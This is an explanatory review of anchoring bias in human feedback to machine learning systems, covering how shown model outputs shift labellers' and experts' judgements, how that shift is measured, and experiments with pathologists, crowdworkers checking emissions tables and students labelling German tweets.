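# Anchoring bias in human feedback to machine learning systems

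## How people correct a machine learning system, and what anchoring is

Machine learning systems depend on people who label data, correct predictions and rate answers. Many of these people see the system's output for an item just before they judge it, and their judgement can shift towards that output. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and they call the value, label or answer that causes it an anchor. "Feedback" here means any human input that goes into training, correcting or evaluating a model.

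Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed people blurred photographs and told them that an image classifier had found a face in each one, marked by a blue box. The reviewer had six seconds to press "Confirm" or drag the box somewhere else. If a reviewer confirms a box that covers only a quarter of the face, the confirmation doesn't show whether the same person, given only the blurred photograph, would have put a box there or said that it contained a face at all. The record is the same whether the reviewer found the face independently or merely saw nothing wrong with the box.

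### What is on the screen when the person answers

Someone who reviews a suggested label (also called a pre-annotation) sees a complete answer along with the item and can keep it with one click. Reviewers can therefore make two errors that are impossible for an unaided labeller, who sees only the item. Undercorrection is accepting a model output that is wrong, and overcorrection is changing one that was right.

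Editing leaves more of the model's work in the result. When a translator corrects a machine translation, the words they don't change stay in the finished text as if a human had chosen them.

People can also correct the model's reasons. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email sorter called EluciDebug that displays the words behind each prediction and lets the user raise or lower their importance. One of their design principles is that users should give feedback by editing the explanation itself. This saves effort, and EluciDebug's users corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as users of a conventional learner. It also makes the model's explanation the starting point of every correction. People would have no such starting point if they wrote their reasons from scratch, an option that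 Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*.

A person who compares two answers from a language model and picks the better one sees model output but is not shown a suggested verdict. Any anchor has to be something like the answer the person read first, or a score that the interface displays beside one of them. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, which may be a score, a ranking, an edit or a written comment. This definition excludes unaided labelling, because it requires the person to have seen an output before answering.

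### Three learning loops

Active learning exists because labels are expensive. An algorithm fits a model to a small set of labelled examples, then picks an item from a large unlabelled pool whose label should be especially informative and asks a person to label it. It adds the answer to the labelled set, refits the model and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The annotator never sees the model's predictions. Teso and colleagues consider this a defect because the annotator cannot tell what the model has learned, but it also prevents the model's answer from anchoring the annotator.

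When the screen shows the model's predictions, the way the algorithm picks items affects how often those anchors are wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, point out that informative selection favours items on which the model is uncertain and likely to be wrong. The annotator would therefore see wrong anchors more often than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

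In coactive learning, the user sees the system's prediction before correcting it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, devised the method for services such as web search, where users see a result anyway. In each round, the system receives a context x (a query) and presents an output y (a ranking). The user returns an improved output ȳ, and the algorithm shifts its weights towards the features of ȳ and away from those of y. ȳ need not be the best possible output. If a search engine presents the ranking A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the algorithm treats B, D, A, C as a better ranking. A is still above C in the new ranking only because the system had placed it there.

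The mathematics of the model shows what anchored corrections would cost. Write U for the usefulness of an output to the user and y* for the best output available. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieves, and ξ is the amount by which a particular correction misses even that share. For their basic algorithm, average regret (the mean gap between the best output and the one presented) after T rounds is at most

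(1/αT) · Σξ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R limits the size of the features and w* is the user's true, unknown set of weights. If people move in the right direction but not far enough, α is small and ξ is zero. The bound grows, but it still shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. Accepting a poor output unchanged is worse. The improvement is then nil, so ξ must be at least α times the whole gap, and after division by α the whole gap stays in the sum. If that happens in a constant share of rounds, the first term never fades. This does not prove that the model stops improving, since the formula is only an upper limit, but the guarantee that it will approach the best output is gone.

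Explanatory interactive learning adds the model's reasons to the display. Teso and Kersting's version, CAIPI, runs as follows:

1. The algorithm fits a model to the labelled examples and selects an informative unlabelled item.
2. The model predicts a label, and a separate program (they use one called LIME) estimates which parts of the item, such as words or image regions, drove the prediction.
3. The person sees the item, the label and the explanation together.
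4. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted. If both look right, the person does nothing.
5. For each marked part the algorithm makes copies of the item in which that part is scrambled or replaced and the label stays the same. It adds them to the training data, so that the model learns not to depend on the part, and returns to step 1.

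Pesenti and colleagues use "debugging session" for the period when a person inspects a series of items, and "update step" for the refitting that follows.

Agreement is the easiest reply in this loop, because it takes no action. Teso and Kersting also warn that early in training the explanations can be arbitrarily bad and can draw the user's attention to irrelevant parts of the item, so they suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds. Their experiments on text could not measure how people respond to such explanations, because a program stood in for the person, and a simulated annotator is not anchored unless someone programs it to be. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies of such loops for text models, four of which used simulated feedback.

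### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

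People can anchor on their own first guesses. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. Unaided labelling therefore removes the model's anchor, but labellers can still anchor on their own first guess.

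Experts can be anchored too. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years' experience on average. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months in the same case, although the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

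A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the wheel isolates the pull that an anchor has even when it has no value as evidence. But a trained classifier's label usually does carry information, and moving towards it can be rational.

### Why anchors pull, and what that implies for corrections

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a later version of this explanation, they stop at the first value they find acceptable. Someone who considers anything from 25 to 45 per cent plausible would stop at 25 if the anchor were 10, and at 45 if it were 65. A reviewer dragging a misplaced box would likewise stop once it looked good enough, so any remaining error would be towards the model's original placement. This explanation implies that reviewers leave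 small errors alone but correct large ones, and that they make fuller corrections when they have more time.

Mussweiler and colleagues object that anchors also move estimates when people find them plausible from the outset and so have no reason to adjust. They propose selective accessibility instead, in which people test whether the anchor might be right and, in doing so, recall facts that fit it. When asked whether the African share is above or below 65 per cent, people think of how large the continent is, and such facts are still the easiest to recall when they make their own estimate. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the label "wolf" on a picture of a dog would notice the pointed ears and grey coat and give less thought to the collar. Extra time may not help, since the reviewer could use it to gather more one-sided evidence, and an explanation that highlights the ears would supply some of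 that evidence. Arguing against the anchor should help, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed reasons against a given value were less affected by it.

Neither account has held up well in recent tests. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in all. Each study limited the time for adjustment, but less time did not produce stronger anchoring. One of the four was a weaker test than planned, because the hurried participants worked faster but did not report feeling more rushed. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified too. Its most direct support was an experiment in which people who had compared the average price of a German car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes". FORRT's replication atlas entry *The use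 of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists one attempt to repeat results from the paper that reported this experiment, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and records it as failed.

Other researchers still defend both mechanisms. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked the eyes of 97 participants and found that, when people estimated prices or quantities, an anchor led to more and larger eye movements and less time spent on the relevant material. They think this suggests that people were looking for confirmation, but the measurements show that the search was faster, not that it was one-sided. The second experiment is better evidence for adjustment, because people made larger and slower adjustments when the anchor was further from the truth, but still didn't adjust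 enough.

Selective memory may not explain anchoring in image labels. Anchors also shift people's estimates of things they can see, such as proportions, and *Perceptual anchoring effects* argues that a memory-based account does not obviously cover judgements that require no recall. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* lists a third possible explanation, that the anchor changes how people interpret the response scale but not what they think of the thing they are rating. A person scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 might then give a different number while holding the same opinion.

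In a side finding, Röseler and colleagues saw anchoring disappear in their study that replaced a numerical estimate with a choice between two options. Accepting or rejecting a label and picking the better of two answers are also choices between two options, so the size of the effect in the wheel experiment is a poor guide to its size in these tasks.

### Automation bias, order effects and confirmation bias

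Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer who confirms every box without looking at the photograph is a pure case of it. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who studies every photograph carefully, and it doesn't require trust in a machine, as the wheel experiment shows. The two biases look the same in the data when a wrong output goes through unchanged. They can be distinguished when the reviewer makes a change, because an anchored correction still tends to be too close to the model's original output.

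Order effects depend on the sequence of items. Pesenti and colleagues distinguish a primacy effect, in which earlier information gets disproportionate weight, from a recency effect, in which later information does. Anchoring on a single output, by contrast, could occur in a session with only one image. The two may well combine if a run of correct boxes raises the reviewer's trust and the next box then influences the reviewer more.

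Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. If a reviewer forms a belief before seeing the model's output, the bias may make them resist the model's label. In the selective accessibility account, anchoring results from the same kind of search, but the hypothesis comes from the model's output.

Studies of AI use these names inconsistently. Pesenti and colleagues use "automation effect" for people's over-reliance on a model after seeing its correct decisions first. This is an order effect, because the order of the decisions causes it. A study's design is a better guide to which bias it measured than the name it uses. To detect anchoring on a single output, researchers have to compare people who judged the same item after seeing different outputs, or after seeing none.

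## Measuring how far a shown output moves a judgement

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right. One group of people labels the photographs without seeing the classifier's labels. Their labels match the classifier's on 72 of the 80 photographs it got right and 6 of the 20 it got wrong. A second group reviews the classifier's labels and accepts 77 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the groups estimates the effect of showing the labels. The usual measures can describe the behaviour in this invented example quite differently.

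### Agreement and correction rates

The simplest measure is the change in agreement with the model. Here agreement rises from 78 per cent in the unaided group to 89 per cent among the reviewers, a change of 11 points. Researchers can compute this without reference labels (the labels they treat as correct when scoring people or models), so they can use it even when nobody knows the right answers. But the 11 points include both helpful and harmful changes. On 5 photographs the classifier's label led people to a right answer, and on 6 it led them to a mistake they would not have made alone.

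The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The overcorrection rate is the share of right outputs that people change, here 3 of 80, or about 4 per cent. Both require reference labels, and neither measures anchoring by itself. The unaided group also gave the classifier's wrong label on 6 of the 20 photographs, or 30 per cent, presumably because some photographs mislead both people and classifiers. Seeing the label therefore accounts for only the other 30 percentage points. Without an unaided group, the full 60 per cent would appear to be due to seeing the label.

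The two rates also tend to move in opposite directions. A reviewer who accepts every label has an overcorrection rate of zero and an undercorrection rate of 100 per cent. If the same reviewer starts changing labels at random, undercorrection falls and overcorrection rises, though the reviewer is no better at spotting errors. A drop in undercorrection is therefore an improvement only if overcorrection hasn't risen to match.

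Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a calculation. They define reliance as the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own. They then compare three expected scores:

- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks between the person's answer and the AI's in each case, using all the available information.
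- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so.
- B is the score that the participants actually achieved.

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is R − Rᵐ, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases is Rᵐ − B. Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but they lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main estimate of R was an upper bound, which would exaggerate that loss, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

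### Right answers overturned by wrong advice

If people answer before and after seeing the model's output, researchers can count how often they replace a correct first answer with the model's wrong one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures the opposite, the share of cases in which people keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. The resulting rate depends heavily on which cases are included in the denominator.

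Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. Wrong advice contradicted a right first answer in 13 per cent of all cases, and people kept their answer in 80 per cent of those. The overturn rate is therefore 20 per cent of those cases, or about 2.6 per cent of all cases. The second figure would fall if the model became more accurate, even if people were no better at resisting its errors. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time. In five of the ten datasets, the aided and unaided conditions used different people or cases, so those datasets cannot show one person changing an answer.

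An overturn rate doesn't count shifts too small to change a person's answer. It also requires people to record a first answer, which they may feel inclined to defend. Reviewers don't ordinarily record one, so a shown output could influence them more.

### Weight of advice

For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

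If someone first estimates 40, sees a model's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved half the distance to the model's estimate, so their score is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A final estimate of 30 gives −0.5 because the person moved away from the advice, and a final estimate of 80 gives 2 because they moved past it.

The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is erratic when the two are close. A person who goes from 59 to 63 after seeing 60 scores 4, even though the three numbers are within four points of each other. Researchers often drop such cases or clip the values to the range 0 to 1. For a similar ratio, *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* discarded the 12.57 per cent of observations outside that range, which removes every case in which someone moved away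 from the anchor or past it.

The measured influence of advice also depends on how it is averaged. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised forecasts after seeing advice from what was described as an enterprise AI. The average weight of advice was 0.38, and different cut-offs barely changed it. A regression on the same rounds gave 0.65. The regression weights each round by the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate, so a gap of 50 counts 25 times as much as a gap of 10. The difference between the two results suggests that participants moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was further away. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who compares one study's average with another's regression could easily conclude that the participants behaved differently when only the method differed.

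The ratio also assumes that a judgement moves along a single line. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people adjusted whole portfolios and often made changes the AI had not recommended. Participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the AI's revised it as much as others did, but less of their revision was towards the AI's portfolio. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how far the AI's output moved a judgement. The same is true when a reviewer rewrites half of a machine translation.

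### Twenty-eight pathology experts

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to one group of 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, with the output of a real cell-detection model on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

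The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the mean distance from the reference value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

To count overturned judgements, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all aided estimates, within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The share must be higher among cases where an expert was right and the AI was wrong, but the paper does not give the number of such cases. The threshold also turns some small changes into reversals,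 since an expert who moves from 24 to 26 per cent has changed the verdict. This may partly explain why the AI caused more reversals for the worse than for the better even though the estimates became more accurate overall.

For the size of the pull, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the aided estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so the two counted almost equally. A second measure gave 0.51. It is a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

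|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This version avoids out-of-range values by ignoring the direction of the change. In the earlier example, with a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, a person who moves down to 30 scores 0.25, the same as someone who moves up to 45. If the advice equals the first estimate, any change gives a score of 0.5. Any random variation between the two rounds therefore produces some apparent reliance.

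That matters because no group of experts repeated the task unaided. A second unaided estimate would also have differed from the first, and some right judgements would have crossed the 25 per cent line. The regression has a related problem. An expert's first estimate is a noisy record of what that expert sees in the tissue, and the AI's estimate tracks the same tissue, so the AI's estimate could help predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert never saw the AI's. Some of the 0.44, and some of the 38 reversals, would probably have appeared even if the experts had been shown no AI estimate.

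Rosbach and colleagues also split the cases by the quality of the advice. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They conclude that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. The experts could tell good advice from poor to some degree, but the split probably exaggerates how well. When an expert's first estimate was far off by chance, the AI's advice was likely to be classed as good, and the expert's second estimate would tend to be better even without it.

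The countdown did not make reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. Reversed estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but each average is based on only 19 cases. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The unaided round also had a countdown, which made first estimates less accurate, so part of this shift may reflect those noisier estimates rather than a stronger pull from the AI.

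More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. It also fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence (out of five) in the unaided estimate, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance. Each extra point of confidence in the aided estimate was associated with 0.08 more reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may increase dependence on it. It is at least as plausible that relying on the AI increases confidence, because people who end up agreeing with it have a reason to feel more confident.

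### When moving towards the model is sensible

The experts' estimates improved with the AI, so a weight of 0.44 may not be a bias. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) raises this objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. In those experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that an AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice trials that matched this figure, but the AI was about 60 per cent accurate in the main task. In the second experiment, workers with the AI did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harmful anchoring. Collins replies that workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring an AI they had good reason to trust. The same workers did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Collins thinks the more common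 problem is that people adjust too far away from good models.

The objection is correct about what movement alone can prove, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a person and a model both estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent and neither is systematically high or low. The person's error has a standard deviation of 10 and the model's has 20. If the final estimate puts weight w on the model and 1 − w on the person, the variance of its error is

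(1 − w)² · 10² + w² · 20²

The variance is smallest at w = 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2, where it equals 64 + 16 = 80. The person working alone has a variance of 100, so giving a little weight to a model helps even when the model is much worse than the person. Above a weight of 0.4, the person would do better without the model. At 0.5, for example, the variance is 25 + 100 = 125.

If the two are swapped, so that the model's standard deviation is 10 and the person's is 20, the best weight on the model becomes 0.8. A weight of 0.44, as in the pathology study, would be more than double the best weight in the first case and just over half of it in the second. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50 per cent as the rational weight to give independent advice, and about 30 per cent as the weight people typically give it. But 50 per cent is the best weight only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate.

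Whether the person's and the model's errors are independent matters just as much. If the more accurate person's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, perhaps because the same blurry images mislead both, the best weight on the model would fall from 0.2 to zero. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make the general point that AI assistance is valuable for the information it adds to what the person already has. People seem to be poor at allowing for this. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reports that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also failed to account for the correlation between the two. The first error lowers the weight on the AI and the second raises it, so the average weight could look reasonable even when both are present.

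People respond to accuracy as they perceive it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Those who believed the AI was 10 points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and those who were 10 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.03 less. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's under-response to AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of AI.

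Another defence of anchoring is that insufficient adjustment can be a rational trade of accuracy for time, as Lieder (2017) argues in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. In the model, as *Pause before action* explains it, a person repeatedly considers a small change and is more likely to make it if the new value seems more probable than the current one. Each step takes time, so it is rational to stop when further accuracy is no longer worth the wait.

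Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people to predict when a bus would leave. Before each prediction, participants said whether it would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The experimenters set no deadline, but varied whether participants lost points for slow answers and for wrong answers. Participants adjusted 24.5 per cent of the way from the anchor to the correct value when only slowness was penalised, and 44.4 per cent when only errors were. This fits the theory but is in some tension with the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which less time to adjust did not strengthen anchoring. The experiments differ in that Lieder and colleagues let people choose how long to think.

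A labeller paid per item has much the same incentive to work quickly as a participant who loses points for every second, so accepting a nearly right box may be rational for the labeller. The error still affects the team that trains a model on the box, which means the data can be inaccurate even when the labeller acts rationally.

### What would make it a bias, and why feedback is different

To show that a model's output biases people's judgements, a study needs a comparison group to detect the shift. It also has to show that the judgements moved further towards the output than was justified, given how accurate the people and the model were, how much their errors overlapped, and what the experimenters told people about the model. Rosbach and colleagues' design leaves both points partly unresolved.

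The second step is unnecessary when the anchor is uninformative, as with the wheel of fortune. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* created uninformative anchors by multiplying each person's own first estimate by preset numbers between 0.2 and 1.8. Such an anchor adds nothing to what the person already knew, so any systematic movement towards it is unwarranted, although participants might reasonably assume that somebody chose the number for a reason.

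When the model is useful, researchers can instead vary how much the person knows that the model doesn't, and check whether the person adjusts the weight they give its output. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* did this with demand forecasts for 20 products. Participants tended to put a constant weight on the algorithm's prediction, whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked. They followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. This is good evidence of a bias, because the right weight differs between the two situations.

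It is also the most worrying pattern for feedback. When a doctor uses an AI to reach a diagnosis, the aim is the best final answer, and blending the two opinions may achieve it. When a person corrects a model, the model's opinion is already on file, and the correction is valuable for the information the model lacks. Write p for the person's own estimate and m for the model's. If the person reports a blend with weight w on the model, the correction that reaches the training data is

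[(1 − w)p + wm] − m = (1 − w)(p − m)

A weight of 0.44 would shrink every correction to 56 per cent of its proper size. In coactive learning terms, the person moves the model in the right direction but not far enough. When people can only accept or reject a label, a correction may disappear.

Blending in a model's estimate can make a dataset less accurate even when every labeller weights it ideally. In the earlier example, the person has a standard deviation of 10 and the model has 20. If n such people label the same item unaided and a researcher averages their answers, their separate errors partly cancel and the variance is 100/n. If each person puts the ideal weight of 0.2 on the model, they all absorb the same model error, and the variance is 64/n + 16. The aided variance is lower with one labeller (80 against 100), but higher with three (37 against 33) and with five (29 against 20). The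 researcher loses nothing by keeping the labels independent, since the model's estimate can still be averaged in afterwards.

Berger and colleagues found an advantage for independent judgement in real decisions too. They compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but less accurate when the AI was wrong. It also required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

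## Suggested labels that people accept or change

Someone who reviews a suggested label only has to decide whether it fits, and needn't consider other labels unless it doesn't, whereas an unaided labeller has to work out which label fits. Even a careful reviewer is doing a different task from the unaided labeller, and each step of it makes the reviewer a little more likely to keep the suggestion.

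### From reading the suggestion to entering a correction

A reviewer who sees a tweet about lockdown rules with the suggested label "support" tests that label first. Suggestions also draw attention to whatever the model has marked. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, mention an earlier project in which annotators marking names in a text tended to overlook those the software had missed.

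The reviewer then looks for evidence and, if the selective accessibility account is right, finds mostly words that seem to support the suggested label. Even in a fair-minded search, accepting the label takes less work than rejecting it, because a single supportive phrase may seem enough to accept it, while rejecting it means finding a label that fits better.

When annotators are unsure about a suggestion, it makes sense for them to accept it if earlier ones were mostly right. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people who corrected grammatical tags for an Alsatian dialect adapted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed. Adapting effort this way saves time, but it lets through the occasional bad suggestion from a usually good source. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) attributes annotators' leaning towards a proposed class to clear cases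 outnumbering ambiguous ones, which makes annotators settle into a rhythm or lose focus.

The last step is entering the answer. Accepting the suggested label usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean opening a menu, typing a number or redrawing an outline. A reviewer who is only fairly sure that the label is wrong therefore has a reason to accept it.

### Checking an AI's reading of emissions tables

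Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this last burden in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. They took the idea from survey research, where respondents are known to avoid answers that trigger follow-up questions. Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a reading presented as AI output, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533", which participants marked as correct or incorrect. ("Scope" refers to the source of the emissions, such as a company's own operations or the electricity it buys.) The researchers had written the readings by hand, with errors modelled on those of real language models.

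They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a reading as incorrect. The other half only had to mark it.
- Half saw three right readings at the start, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent.

The remaining seven readings, four wrong and three right, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results.

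Participants who had to type corrections made fewer of them. They accepted more wrong readings but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the typing requirement and 66 per cent without it, a small but statistically significant difference. In a regression that took account of participants' characteristics, accuracy did not differ. The paper's abstract stresses the wrong readings that participants accepted and presents the requirement as harmful, but these results don't show that it was harmful overall.

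Typing therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject a reading, whether it was right or wrong. One plausible reason is that participants who only felt uneasy about a reading had to either find a better value in the table or drop the objection. The accuracy measure also covers only the verdict, and a verdict of "incorrect" is of limited use as a label without a replacement value.

Whether this trade is good depends on what the labels are for. Preventing needless changes improves a dataset's accuracy more when most suggestions are right, as in many real projects, than it did here, where most of the scored readings were wrong. But if the aim is to learn where the model fails, each missed error means one less correction to learn from. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects, so that finding an error doesn't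 create extra work for the person who finds it.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Whether the AI's first three readings were right or wrong had no detectable effect on how people handled the other seven. Beck and colleagues had expected first impressions to matter, partly because Nourani and colleagues had found that people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged each reading afresh. Another possibility is that some participants didn't notice the early errors and so had no reason to think worse of the AI. The result is good evidence against a large effect in a ten-item task, but weaker evidence about sessions that last for hours.

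The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or, with only one person in ten eligible, too unlikely to motivate participants. But if they didn't understand the accounting rules, more motivation would not have helped them answer correctly.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the experimental conditions did. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong readings and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct readings. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved much like those who favoured AI. The differences persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that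 help them.

The advantage of scepticism also depends on how often the model is wrong. In this experiment, the model was wrong on four of the seven scored readings, so a participant who rejected all seven would have been right on 57 per cent of them. In an invented example, a trusting reviewer accepts 40 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, while a sceptical reviewer accepts 25 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 30 per cent of right ones. On this experiment's mix of readings, the sceptical reviewer is more accurate, at 73 per cent against 69. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the trusting reviewer is more accurate, at 78 per cent against about 71. A team that chose sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could therefore end up with worse labels, although it would catch more of the model's mistakes.

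### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82 per cent of the readings that contained a misspelled number, such as one with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of those in which the number was in the table but belonged to another year or scope. This small difference would be expected if some people only searched the table for the suggested number, because they would find a number from the wrong column but not a misspelled one.

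Detection fell to 31 per cent when the number broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Anchoring is one possible reason, but people who had seen no suggestion might have chosen the same wrong number. The results for one table, from BlackBerry, suggest that the rules themselves were the difficulty. The AI's reading was right, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Anchoring would have made them more likely to accept it.

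Beck and colleagues could not include a group without suggestions. Their experiment therefore shows what makes people more or less willing to accept a suggested reading, but not how many of the accepted errors the suggestions caused.

### Students who labelled German tweets

An earlier study, by a different Beck, is more favourable to suggested labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them label tweets about measures against the pandemic as support, opposition, neutral comment or unrelated. One group worked unaided. The second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third began with the same model, but in the second half of the task the model also learned from each student's own labels.

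On tweets with expert labels, the unaided group was right 71 per cent of the time, the second group 91 per cent and the third 83 per cent. Beck, Lee and colleagues found that the acceptance rate barely changed as students grew used to the model, going from 73 to 72 per cent in the second group and from 68 to 69 per cent in the third. Students often overruled the model when it mistook an unrelated tweet for a comment on government measures, such as one that joked that extraordinary times call for extraordinary measures and reported that a Hamburg pub now had a working door lock.

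The researchers concluded that the students remained critical of the suggestions, and the model's accuracy gives this some support. The model was right on only 68 per cent of tweets held back from its training, so a careful reviewer should have rejected many of its suggestions, as these students did.

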